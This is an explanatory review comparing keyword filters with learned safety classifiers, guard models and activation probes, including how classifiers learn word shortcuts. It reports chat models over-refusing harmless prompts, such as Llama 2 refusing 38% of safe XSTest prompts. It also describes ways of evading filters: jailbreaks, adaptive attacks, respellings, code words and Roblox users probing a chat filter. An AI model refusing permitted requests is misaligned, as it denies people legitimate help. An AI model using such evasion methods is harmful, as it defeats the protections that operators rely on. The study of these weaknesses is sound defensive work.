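# Do learned safety classifiers share the out-of-distribution weakness of keyword lists?

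## What do keyword lists and intent-judging classifiers do, and what would a shared weakness be?

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run software that checks what users type, what the model writes back, or both, and blocks or flags text it classifies as harmful. The simplest tool is a keyword list, a fixed set of words or patterns, and the software blocks or flags any text that matches one of them. The alternative is a learned safety classifier, a model that scores text as harmful or harmless, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. It is meant to judge what a request is for, while a keyword list only checks which words the request contains. Keyword lists are known to miss harmful requests that look unlike anything their writers thought of. It is less obvious whether learned classifiers have the same weakness, partly because "the same weakness"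 could mean several things.

### How a keyword list decides

A program compares the text with each entry in a keyword list and blocks it if any entry matches, without considering the rest of the sentence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits one such list, a sexual vocabulary that developers have used to clean web text before training language models on it. A single listed term is enough for removal, "with no attention to context".

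Lists can be large, and their makers can choose the entries with some care. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a safety system for school pupils that begins with about 20,000 keywords. They rank each keyword $w$ by how much more common it is in unsafe texts than in safe ones:

$$S(w) = \frac{(N_{unsafe}(w)+\alpha)\,/\,(N_{unsafe}(\neg w)+\alpha)}{(N_{safe}(w)+\alpha)\,/\,(N_{safe}(\neg w)+\alpha)}$$

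Here $N(w)$ counts the texts with the keyword, $N(\neg w)$ counts the texts without it, and $\alpha$, typically 1, prevents division by zero. Suppose a word occurs in 90 of 1,000 unsafe texts and 10 of 1,000 safe ones. Its score of about 9 makes it a strong sign of unsafe text, but a list that contained it would also block the ten safe texts. Fei and colleagues therefore use only the top-ranked words for immediate screening, and apply the remaining words after a learned classifier has evaluated the context.

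### How a learned classifier decides

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama Guard* how they built a classifier that Meta released. They took opening messages from an existing set of conversations, had a language model write replies, and asked an in-house team to label each prompt and reply as safe or as belonging to a category of harm. This gave 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on three quarters of the data, adjusting its weights until its verdicts tended to match the labels.

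Given a new text, Llama Guard produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and the probability it assigns to that word serves as a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The threshold is often one half, as it is for the harm categories in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026). Fei and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes a query that scores 0.04 or below, blocks one that scores above 0.92, and sends anything in between to a module that steers the reply towards safe guidance.

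This procedure gives the model each text's label but not the reason for it. Training rewards the model for matching the labels, however it does so.

Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The same model can check either the user's side of a conversation or the assistant's, depending on its instructions. *WildGuard* (2024) adds a third task, recognising whether a response is a refusal. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) says that WildGuard aims to "identify malicious intent in user prompts". Some systems of this general type, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are in commercial use.

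An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt, rather than the text itself. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens (word fragments) of the prompt. This gives a vector $x$ with between 3,584 and 5,120 entries, depending on the model. The probe computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned from 450 labelled prompts, and classifies the prompt as unsafe if the score is above zero. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs no separate model to read the request, which *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites as an advantage of probes as runtime monitors. A probe can also flag a prompt before the model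 has written anything, as Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Linear Probes*.

The remaining kind is the prompted judge, a general language model that an operator instructs to classify text. It is "learned" only in a loose sense, since it relies on its general training and has not been trained on labelled examples for the task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, obtained scores from such judges by comparing the probabilities each judge assigned to two continuations, one calling the prompt high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. A prompted judge does not have to judge intent. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion that concerns only whether sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant in the content. An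 operator who uses that criterion is asking for something rather like a flexible keyword list.

Usage in the field is less tidy than these definitions. *GuardReasoner* (2025), for example, counts some prompted models among guard models.

### What the measurements mean

The training distribution is the range of text, topics and styles that a classifier's training examples represent. An out-of-distribution request differs from those examples in wording, format, language, subject or kind of harm. Llama Guard's training distribution was uneven. Among the labelled prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning, 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons, and 89 concerned suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues split their data at random, so their in-house test items came from the same distribution as the training items. They also used two public benchmarks.

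The counts below are invented.

| Requests | Harmful requests flagged | Recall | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training examples | 90 of 100 | 90% | 18 of 900 | 2% |
| Unlike the training examples | 60 of 100 | 60% | 45 of 900 | 5% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The generalisation gap is performance on data like the training data minus performance on data unlike it. In the table, the gap in recall is 30 percentage points.

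A classifier's recall means little without the share of harmless items it flags, and vice versa, because lowering the threshold usually raises both. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a small guard classifier whose recall was 85% at a threshold of 0.37. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raised recall to 100% but reduced accuracy from 80% to 58.5%. The share of harmless items flagged, calculated from the reported precision and accuracy, rose from 25% to 83%.

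AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful one scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

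A classifier with a respectable AUC can still be a poor filter, though. Harmful requests are presumably rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every harmful request, so operators care most about recall at very low false positive rates. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.826 for one version of Llama Guard, but a recall of 32% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 3.3% at a rate of 0.1%. McKenzie and colleagues, who tried to detect high-stakes conversations rather than harmful requests specifically, found 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate for their best probe and 55% for the best language-model classifier.

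A threshold that works on one set of requests may also fail on another. When Tsatsos set the thresholds of four probes to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, the probes caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

All of these figures measure agreement with labels, and labels can be wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues examined a sample of their classifier's errors and judged that a substantial share came from doubtful labels. Some were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one.", which annotators had marked unsafe because of a surrounding conversation that the classifier never received. The developers were assessing their own model, so their judgement deserves some skepticism, but a fragment like this one is clearly not unsafe on its own.

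### One pair of requests, two systems

A keyword list with the entry "kill" blocks the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. The same list passes a harmful request that contains no listed word. Both decisions are wrong, even though the list is working exactly as its writers specified. They could add exceptions for "Python process", killing weeds, and killing time, but somebody has to think of each case first.

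Suppose a learned classifier was trained on many harmless sentences containing "kill" as well as harmful ones. The word alone would then predict little, so the classifier would have to learn some other difference between the two groups. The obvious candidate is what the user wants done, and to whom. The Python question might score 0.02 and pass, while the harmful request might score 0.95 because its purpose resembles that of harmful training examples worded differently. A system that really judged purpose should get both cases right, because purpose does not depend on any one word.

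A classifier trained to judge intent may instead react to particular words. If "kill" had occurred almost only in harmful training examples, a model could match the labels very well by reacting to the word, and training would not correct it. The Python example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process". Llama 2, a chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its original system prompt. *XSTest* attributes this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words that the model acquired from skewed training data. That is plausible, but the researchers could not check it because Meta had not published the data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows a fine-tuned Llama 2 refusing the Python question itself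 as a request for help with "illegal or harmful activities".

These refusals come from chat models, and a dedicated classifier could do better. The refusals still show that a large network trained on examples can make the mistake typical of keyword lists.

### Three weaknesses that the two might share

Keyword lists have three separate defects, and a learned classifier could have any of them without the others. A probe might always distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person, yet miss an entire kind of fraud that its training set left out. A guard model might do well on every published test and still fail against someone who spends a weekend trying to get around it.

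A keyword list misses harmful requests that contain none of its terms. A classifier could similarly miss kinds of requests that were not labelled in its training data, but it may generalise to them, which a list cannot do. Recall on requests from outside the training distribution, such as newly written ones or a kind of harm that the developers deliberately withheld from training, would show whether it does. If recall holds up at the same false positive rate, the classifier does not share this weakness. If recall drops, the size of the drop matters, because a classifier that falls from 90% to 60% still generalises to many unfamiliar requests.

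Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters (two word lists and two learned classifiers) over sentences from the web. On 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged, three guard models each returned between 3,921 and 10,800 "unsafe" verdicts. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which no filter in the audit was built to detect. The guard models' verdicts probably reflect, in part, a coverage gap common to lists and classifiers, but they don't prove that the sentences were harmful. In a separately annotated sample, human readers would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a guard model flagged.

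**Reliance on shortcuts.** A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a request harmful. A keyword list relies entirely on shortcuts. A classifier may learn one without anyone noticing, and it will then tend to flag harmless requests that have the feature and pass harmful ones that lack it. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their model flagged a question about whether one can "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge".

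A good test of whether a classifier relies on vocabulary keeps the words the same and changes the purpose, or the reverse. Another is to train a crude classifier on the text alone and measure how much better the sophisticated one performs. Tsatsos did both on the XSTest prompts. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were picking up more than vocabulary there. On a second collection, their advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model. Agreement between a classifier and a keyword list is weaker evidence of a shared weakness, since both may be right.

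**A persistent attacker can find errors.** Anyone who can submit text to a keyword list and see the result can vary the text until something passes. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or framing a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the large majority of forbidden questions in a domain. Average recall is a poor guide to how well a filter withstands repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier that misses one version of a request may catch all the similar versions or may miss them too.

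A static test, which uses a fixed set of items written without feedback from the classifier under test, cannot settle whether classifiers share this weakness. That requires an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the classifier's decisions, and a record of how often the attack succeeds and how much effort it takes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* pursues a stricter standard, mathematical proof that every point in a defined region of the classifier's input space scores above the threshold, but such a proof covers only that region. Without proof, the comparison with keyword lists depends on how much effort an attacker needs. Both may have errors that an attacker can eventually find, but it would still matter a great deal if finding them took five minutes for one and several months for the other.

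## What did learned classifiers fix that keyword lists could not?

Keyword lists block harmless text that happens to contain a listed word, as with the Python question, and pass harmful text that avoids the listed words or respells them. Editing the list can reduce either failure, but usually makes the other one worse.

The reason is simple enough to write down. Let $F(L)$ be the set of texts that a list $L$ flags, and let $L'$ be the same list with some entries added. One match is enough to flag a text, so

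$$L \subseteq L' \;\Rightarrow\; F(L) \subseteq F(L')$$

When an operator adds entries to a keyword list, the list still flags everything it did before, and perhaps more. Recall and the false positive rate therefore each rise or stay the same. When the operator deletes entries, each falls or stays the same.

Adding a slur with no innocent meaning to a keyword list blocks few harmless posts, but adding a code word blocks many more. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) describes hateful tweets that refer to a community by a code word that other people still use in its regular sense. An operator who lists the word blocks all of those people, but one who leaves it out misses the hateful tweets.

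Lowering a learned classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off, but developers can also retrain the classifier, which changes how it ranks texts. Some harmless texts containing "kill" can then rank lower, and some harmful texts without it can rank higher. Retraining can therefore reduce both error rates at once, but whether it did has to be tested.

### Word lists and classifiers on the same text

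Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, checked a word list against human judgement. They sampled about 25,000 tweets containing at least one term from Hatebase, a lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and had three or more people label each tweet. Majorities labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive but not hateful, and about 17% neither. Some of the innocuous tweets were in the sample because the lexicon included "bird" and "charlie".

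The lexicon's precision, the share of flagged texts that belong to the target category, was thus about 5% under the researchers' fairly strict definition of hate speech. A list meant to catch offensive language in general would have had much higher precision on the same tweets.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the 24,802 tweets that had a majority label. It relied largely on the words and short phrases in each tweet. Its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, and its false positive rate works out at between 4% and 5%. Its precision was much higher than the list's, but their recall can't be compared fairly. Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the list had perfect recall by construction, and nobody counted the hateful tweets that contained no listed term. The researchers also fitted the final model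 to the whole dataset before using it to label the same tweets, which may have inflated its scores.

This early classifier made both of the keyword list's kinds of error, though with far fewer false alarms. The hateful tweets it misclassified as innocuous tended to contain no slurs or curse words, and it was less reliable on rarer targets, such as Chinese people. It also wrongly flagged a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor.

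*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) ran a cleaner comparison on prompts for image generators. Some of these products, including Midjourney, have blocked prompts that contain specific words. A language model wrote unsafe prompts, each built around one of 723 harmful concepts, and then a safe version of each. The researchers also made two altered copies of the unsafe prompts, one with the concept replaced by a synonym and the other with it replaced by an optimised string.

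They tested a word list containing the concepts, a prompted judge, and their own system, Latent Guard. Latent Guard is a small learned layer on top of the image generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. It compares the prompt with each concept on a list and blocks the prompt if any concept is close enough in meaning. Training covered 578 concepts. The accuracies below are for the other 145, which were on the list during the test but not in the training data. Each column covers 9,826 unsafe prompts and the same number of safe ones.

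| System | Concept named | Synonym | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Prompted judge | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list performed best of the three when the unsafe prompt named the concept, but slightly worse than chance when the prompt used synonyms.

Liu and colleagues give no separate error rates here, but we can partly reconstruct them because the test used equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. With that balance, recall minus the false positive rate equals twice the accuracy, minus one. For the word list on synonyms this is about −4 points, so the list flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones. The safe prompts were identical in all three columns, so the false positive rate did not change and the whole drop in accuracy came from recall. Between the first column and the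 second, the list's recall fell by about 83 points and Latent Guard's by about 9.

This is fairly direct evidence that a learned system can stop depending on exact wording. The prompts were synthetic, though, and the test favoured both systems that used the concept list, because the list covered every harmful concept in the test. On two collections of unsafe prompts that other researchers assembled, the word list's accuracy was 47% and 49%, while Latent Guard's was 79% and 70%, with thresholds tuned on each collection.

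Liu and colleagues then randomly removed concepts from Latent Guard's list. Its accuracy on the first collection fell from 79% to 60% with half of the concepts left, and to 55% with a tenth left. So Latent Guard largely overcame the problem of wording, but its coverage still depended on somebody thinking of each concept. They also trained a plain classifier on the same data. It had no concept list for anyone to maintain, but its accuracy on that collection was 74%, lower than Latent Guard's with the full list.

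### HateCheck and the habits of early classifiers

Overall accuracy does little to explain why a classifier makes errors. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tries to narrow down the reasons with 29 tests for hate-speech classifiers, each aimed at a single ability. The researchers chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and the other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case is a minimal change to a hateful one, so a model that reacts only to the words the two share will get one of them wrong.

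The researchers produced 3,901 short cases, most of them by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five annotators judged each case. The researchers then dropped the cases with weak agreement, along with any others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

The researchers tested four models. Two were copies of BERT, an early language model, one fine-tuned on Davidson's tweets and the other on about 100,000 tweets published by Founta and colleagues. The remaining two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly on some of the tests.

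| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Altered spelling (range over five tests) | Hateful | 43.9–69.9 | 37.6–58.6 | 68.2–88.7 | 0.0–22.5 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
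| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quotation of hate to denounce it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Even Perspective, the best model overall, flagged 96% of the negated cases, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and most of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. SiftNinja did well on negation because it flagged hardly anything, but it still flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility.

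Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had to some extent learned "overly simplistic keyword-based decision rules", for instance that slurs are hateful. But the models had also learned to use context for some words. Perspective flagged every hateful statement that used profanity and allowed 98% of the harmless profanity, and no list of swear words could do both. It also flagged 85% of the implicit derogation, which expresses contempt without openly hateful words.

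Learned classifiers were also only a partial fix for altered spelling. A list of exact words misses a respelled word unless someone has added that spelling. Perspective caught at least two thirds of the cases on each of the five spelling tests, but its accuracy was well below the 98.6% it reached on plainly worded hatred. The two BERT models lost more accuracy, and each fell below 50% on at least two of the tests.

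Some of this behavior probably came from the training data. The two BERT models had the same architecture, but on neutral statements that name a group, such as "I live with two Muslims", the one trained on Davidson's tweets was right in 21% of cases and the other in 59%. A keyword list had selected all of Davidson's tweets, so the first model had no examples of tweets without a listed term, hateful or not. This may be one way a list's blind spots end up in a classifier, though HateCheck can't confirm it because it tests only outputs. Davidson and colleagues had themselves recommended looking for hateful training examples that don't depend on particular keywords.

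A good HateCheck result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test cases are artificial and average about nine words. The researchers did not run a keyword list on them, so the suite does not directly compare classifiers with keyword lists. The models tested are also several generations old, and their scores don't show how current guard models would perform. The method, however, has remained in use. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied it to a chat model, and Röttger later used similar contrasting pairs in XSTest.

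### Lists in front of classifiers

An operator can use a keyword list and a classifier together. If a program blocks text only when both flag it, its false positive rate is at most the lower of the two tools' rates, and its recall is also at most the lower of the two. If the program blocks text when either flags it, its recall is at least the higher of the two, but it makes every false positive that either tool makes.

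*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents about potentially dangerous biology out of a language model's training data so that the model would never learn the material. It removed a document only if a keyword list and a learned classifier both flagged it. To build the list, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on such topics, and pruning left 6,178 terms. Documents with two or more of these terms went to the classifier, which made the final decision.

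On a test set of about 30,000 labelled documents, the list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, which implies a false positive rate of nearly 70%. The rate was this high partly because about a third of the harmless documents were in the set because the list had already flagged them, and many of the others were biology papers. The list flagged 8.4% of roughly 410 million ordinary training documents.

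In a later and smaller batch of training data, the list flagged 9.36% of the documents, and the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore rescued almost half of what the list would have thrown away. The researchers had settled on a threshold that removed about 5% of the batch, however, so the size of the rescue was partly their own choice. The models they trained afterwards are better evidence that the rescued documents were worth having:

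| Filtering | Score on hazardous biology | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List, with the classifier added for the later batch | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Adding the classifier raised general knowledge by more than two points and hazardous knowledge by half a point. Differences this small between individual training runs could be partly luck.

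A pipeline of this kind cannot catch a document that the keyword list lets through. The list's 98% recall is reassuring only for documents that resemble the papers it came from, or the lectures, exams and articles that a language model made from those papers. O'Brien and colleagues were also filtering web pages, whose writers had no reason to avoid the listed terms. The figure probably doesn't apply to a filter on requests, because users who want a harmful answer have a reason to avoid those terms.

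Systems in which a word match alone can block also wrongly block more ordinary prompts. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) examines defences for a chatbot that holds a secret password. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, defences without a substring check (a search for particular strings) wrongly blocked at most 0.5% of ordinary prompts, while those with one blocked between 1.9% and 3.4%. The two-tier keyword list of Fei and colleagues is one way to limit these wrongful blocks.

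### How Roblox users adapted to a live filter

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could see a filter's decisions and respond to them. Roblox is a gaming platform with many child users, and its software replaces filtered chat text with hash signs. The researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and transcribed it automatically, yielding 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. About 4% of the messages contained masked text.

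The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages, to see what users did after the filter masked something. They sorted the responses into six categories. Three concern the form of a word: altered spelling, substituted characters and code words. The other three are rewording, spreading content over several messages, and trial and error to find out what the filter would pass. Users often combined these methods and refined them over successive messages, in effect carrying out adaptive attacks by hand.

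The study doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed. Kaushik and colleagues chose the 94 users because the filter had repeatedly masked their messages, and they stopped reading when no new categories appeared, so we can infer little from the sample about how common the behaviour is. They saw only public servers, and only the text that remained after filtering. Without the hidden text, nobody can calculate the filter's recall or false positive rate.

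The study also does not establish what kind of filter Roblox uses. The researchers infer that it is "not purely keyword-based" from a case in which it masked a whole phrase and from Roblox's own documentation. A keyword list can contain phrases, so the masking proves little, and the documentation is not detailed enough to show how much of the filtering a learned model does. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether classifiers withstand adaptation better than lists do.

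One of its findings matters for any type of filter, though. Some of the harmful exchanges, particularly attempts to gain a child's trust, consisted of individually unremarkable messages. A classifier that receives one message at a time cannot judge a purpose that emerges over ten, however well it is trained. Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging whole conversations instead. They concede that doing so for every user would be expensive, and suggest reserving it for users whose messages the filter has already masked several times.

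### What lists still do better

Kaushik and colleagues also advise using lists more. They suggest that exact and approximate string matching against regularly updated collections of slang might catch respelled words better than a language model, and with fewer resources. They did not test this, but it is reasonable for spellings that moderators have already seen.

Keyword lists are still faster than learned classifiers, but by less than they used to be. O'Brien and colleagues could use a keyword list to check hundreds of millions of documents on ordinary processors and send fewer than one in ten to the classifier. The prompted judge in Liu's comparison took 0.38 seconds per prompt, but Latent Guard took about a millisecond with 578 concepts, so a small learned model can also be fast enough for most purposes.

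Lists are also much easier to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 of their terms, which includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Anyone who reads the sample can predict that a harmless biology paper with two such terms will go to the classifier. No one can discover that BERT mishandles negation by reading its weights, which is why Röttger and colleagues needed thousands of test cases. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) adds a legal reason why inspection matters. Detection of hate speech can lead to punishment, and a person can contest a mistake more easily if the operator can point to the word that caused it.

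Simple rules can be very precise when the target is narrow. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compares scanners for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. At one threshold, a heuristic scanner produced no false positives. Davidson and colleagues likewise advised anyone who must use a lexicon to prefer a small, precise one to a large one with higher recall.

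Finally, an operator can correct a list immediately. Deleting "bird" cannot create a new false positive, because a shorter list never flags anything that the longer one passed. Fixing a classifier's errors on negation requires collecting new examples and retraining it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the additional data might introduce other biases. Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard partly so that its operator could add a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining.

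## Do learned classifiers respond to intent or to surface features?

The hate-speech classifiers tested in HateCheck seem to have learned shortcuts from their training data, and any classifier trained on labels could do the same. This problem, called shortcut learning, arises because training reinforces every feature that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, whether or not the feature has anything to do with harm.

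### Why training rewards shortcuts

Logistic regression, the simple model that Davidson and colleagues used, makes the reason easy to see. The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ of a text by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the text is harmful. The label $y$ is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. At each step, training changes the weight in proportion to

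$$\Delta w_j \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

A weight therefore grows if its feature is common in harmful texts that still score too low.

Suppose a word occurs in 95 of 100 harmful training texts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. An untrained model gives every text a probability of 0.5, so the sum for that word is 0.225, compared with 0.25 for a feature that tracks harmful intent perfectly. Training would therefore slightly favour intent if the model started with both features. But the word is already in the text, while a language model has to learn to work out intent from the whole sentence. By the time it starts to do so, it may already fit most of the examples using the word. A harmful text with a score of 0.99 contributes a fiftieth of what it did at the start, so the remaining examples give the model little training signal for learning the better feature.

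*Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) reports that training error fell faster on examples with words strongly tied to one label, and that those words influenced the models' decisions more than random words did.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, make a similar argument about models that learn to refuse harmful requests. In their simplified model, the output is a weighted sum of an intent feature, which varies a great deal between requests, and a shortcut feature, which hardly varies. The updates to the shortcut's weight are less noisy, so training fits it sooner. Because refusals are much alike, the shortcut can fit them almost perfectly, and the errors disappear before the model has learned much about intent. In mathematics the correct answers all differ, so a nearly constant feature cannot fit them and the remaining errors push the model to learn more.

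The researchers present this argument as a heuristic. It fits training in which refusal is nearly always correct better than it fits a classifier with two labels, because a feature that hardly varies cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The point about disappearing errors applies to both cases.

### What a set of activation probes had learned

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activation probes had learned shortcuts. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, trained on a language model's activations at the last token of each prompt. The prompts came from one harmful collection and one harmless collection, with at most 500 from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

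The researchers then trained probes for seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Recall ranged from 0% to 43.4% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, the probes wrongly flagged between 4.8% and 20.8%.

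One probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. It had presumably learned some difference other than harmfulness between its two training collections. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca of instructions, so the probe may have learned to tell a question from an instruction, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. They found that the choice of layer made little difference. Probes on first-layer activations, which a model computes before most of its processing of the sentence, reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts and 23% to 33% on AdvBench.

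To find out what the probes were reacting to, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts so that the content became harmless while the grammar and length stayed the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These "cleaned" prompts are harmless, so a good classifier should pass them. The probes' accuracy on them was between 8% and 37%, which means that they wrongly flagged between 63% and 92%. An accuracy of about 20% on this test is therefore a false positive rate of about 80%. (The paper's wording is confusing here, and one caption describes the result as high accuracy on malicious content. The next experiment makes sense only if passing a cleaned prompt counts as correct.)

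GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning. The table converts the accuracies to the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged. An ideal probe would flag 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the other two.

| Model and source of the prompts | Original, harmful | Cleaned, harmless | Cleaned and paraphrased, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 75.6 | 17.3 |
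| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

A keyword list with the entry "bomb" would have let the bread question through. The probes flagged most prompts of this kind even though the dangerous word was gone, so they were relying mainly on the form of the sentence. They also seem to have reacted to alarming vocabulary, since their false positive rate on XSTest's safe prompts was between 40% and 80%.

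### How much the probe results prove

Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which ignore grammar and meaning. The simplest version counts how often each word $w$ occurs in a prompt, $n_w$, and adds up

$$\sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

plus a constant for how common each label is. With single words or pairs of words as features, accuracy on familiar collections was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. The researchers suggest that the probes may therefore rely on surface patterns too.

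The Naive Bayes result shows that words are enough to tell these collections apart. It doesn't show that probes rely only on words, because a probe that judged purpose perfectly would also score close to 100% on the same collections. The result does undermine the earlier practice of citing near-perfect accuracy on such collections as evidence that probes detect harm. In Tsatsos's results on XSTest, probes clearly outperformed the best text-only classifier, which is a reason to think that some probes pick up more than vocabulary.

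The cleaned prompts are much better evidence because they change the purpose but keep the form. If purpose had determined a probe's score, most of these prompts would have passed. The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because the researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts. These probes classify most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones, so the paraphrased prompts might have passed regardless of their purpose. A fairer test would have included harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way.

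The result may not extend far beyond these probes. Every harmful training example came from one collection and every harmless one from another, so training did not penalise a probe for learning a collection's style. Developers of guard models usually combine many sources. The language models also did far better than the probes that read their activations. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. These collections are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the failure seems to come mostly from what the probes learned from a narrow set of examples, not from what the models can recognise.

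*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, removes the words that best predict the label. The AUC of its probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far below chance, so the probes were still responding to something in the remaining text, but they tended to rank examples in the wrong order. The result is strong evidence that the deleted words mattered, but the paper's term for the probes, "keyword counter", is probably too simple.

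### Do guard models have the same habits?

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for word shortcuts in guard models, which learn from much larger and more varied data. They began with WildGuard's training set and scored how strongly each word $w$ goes with a label $y$:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

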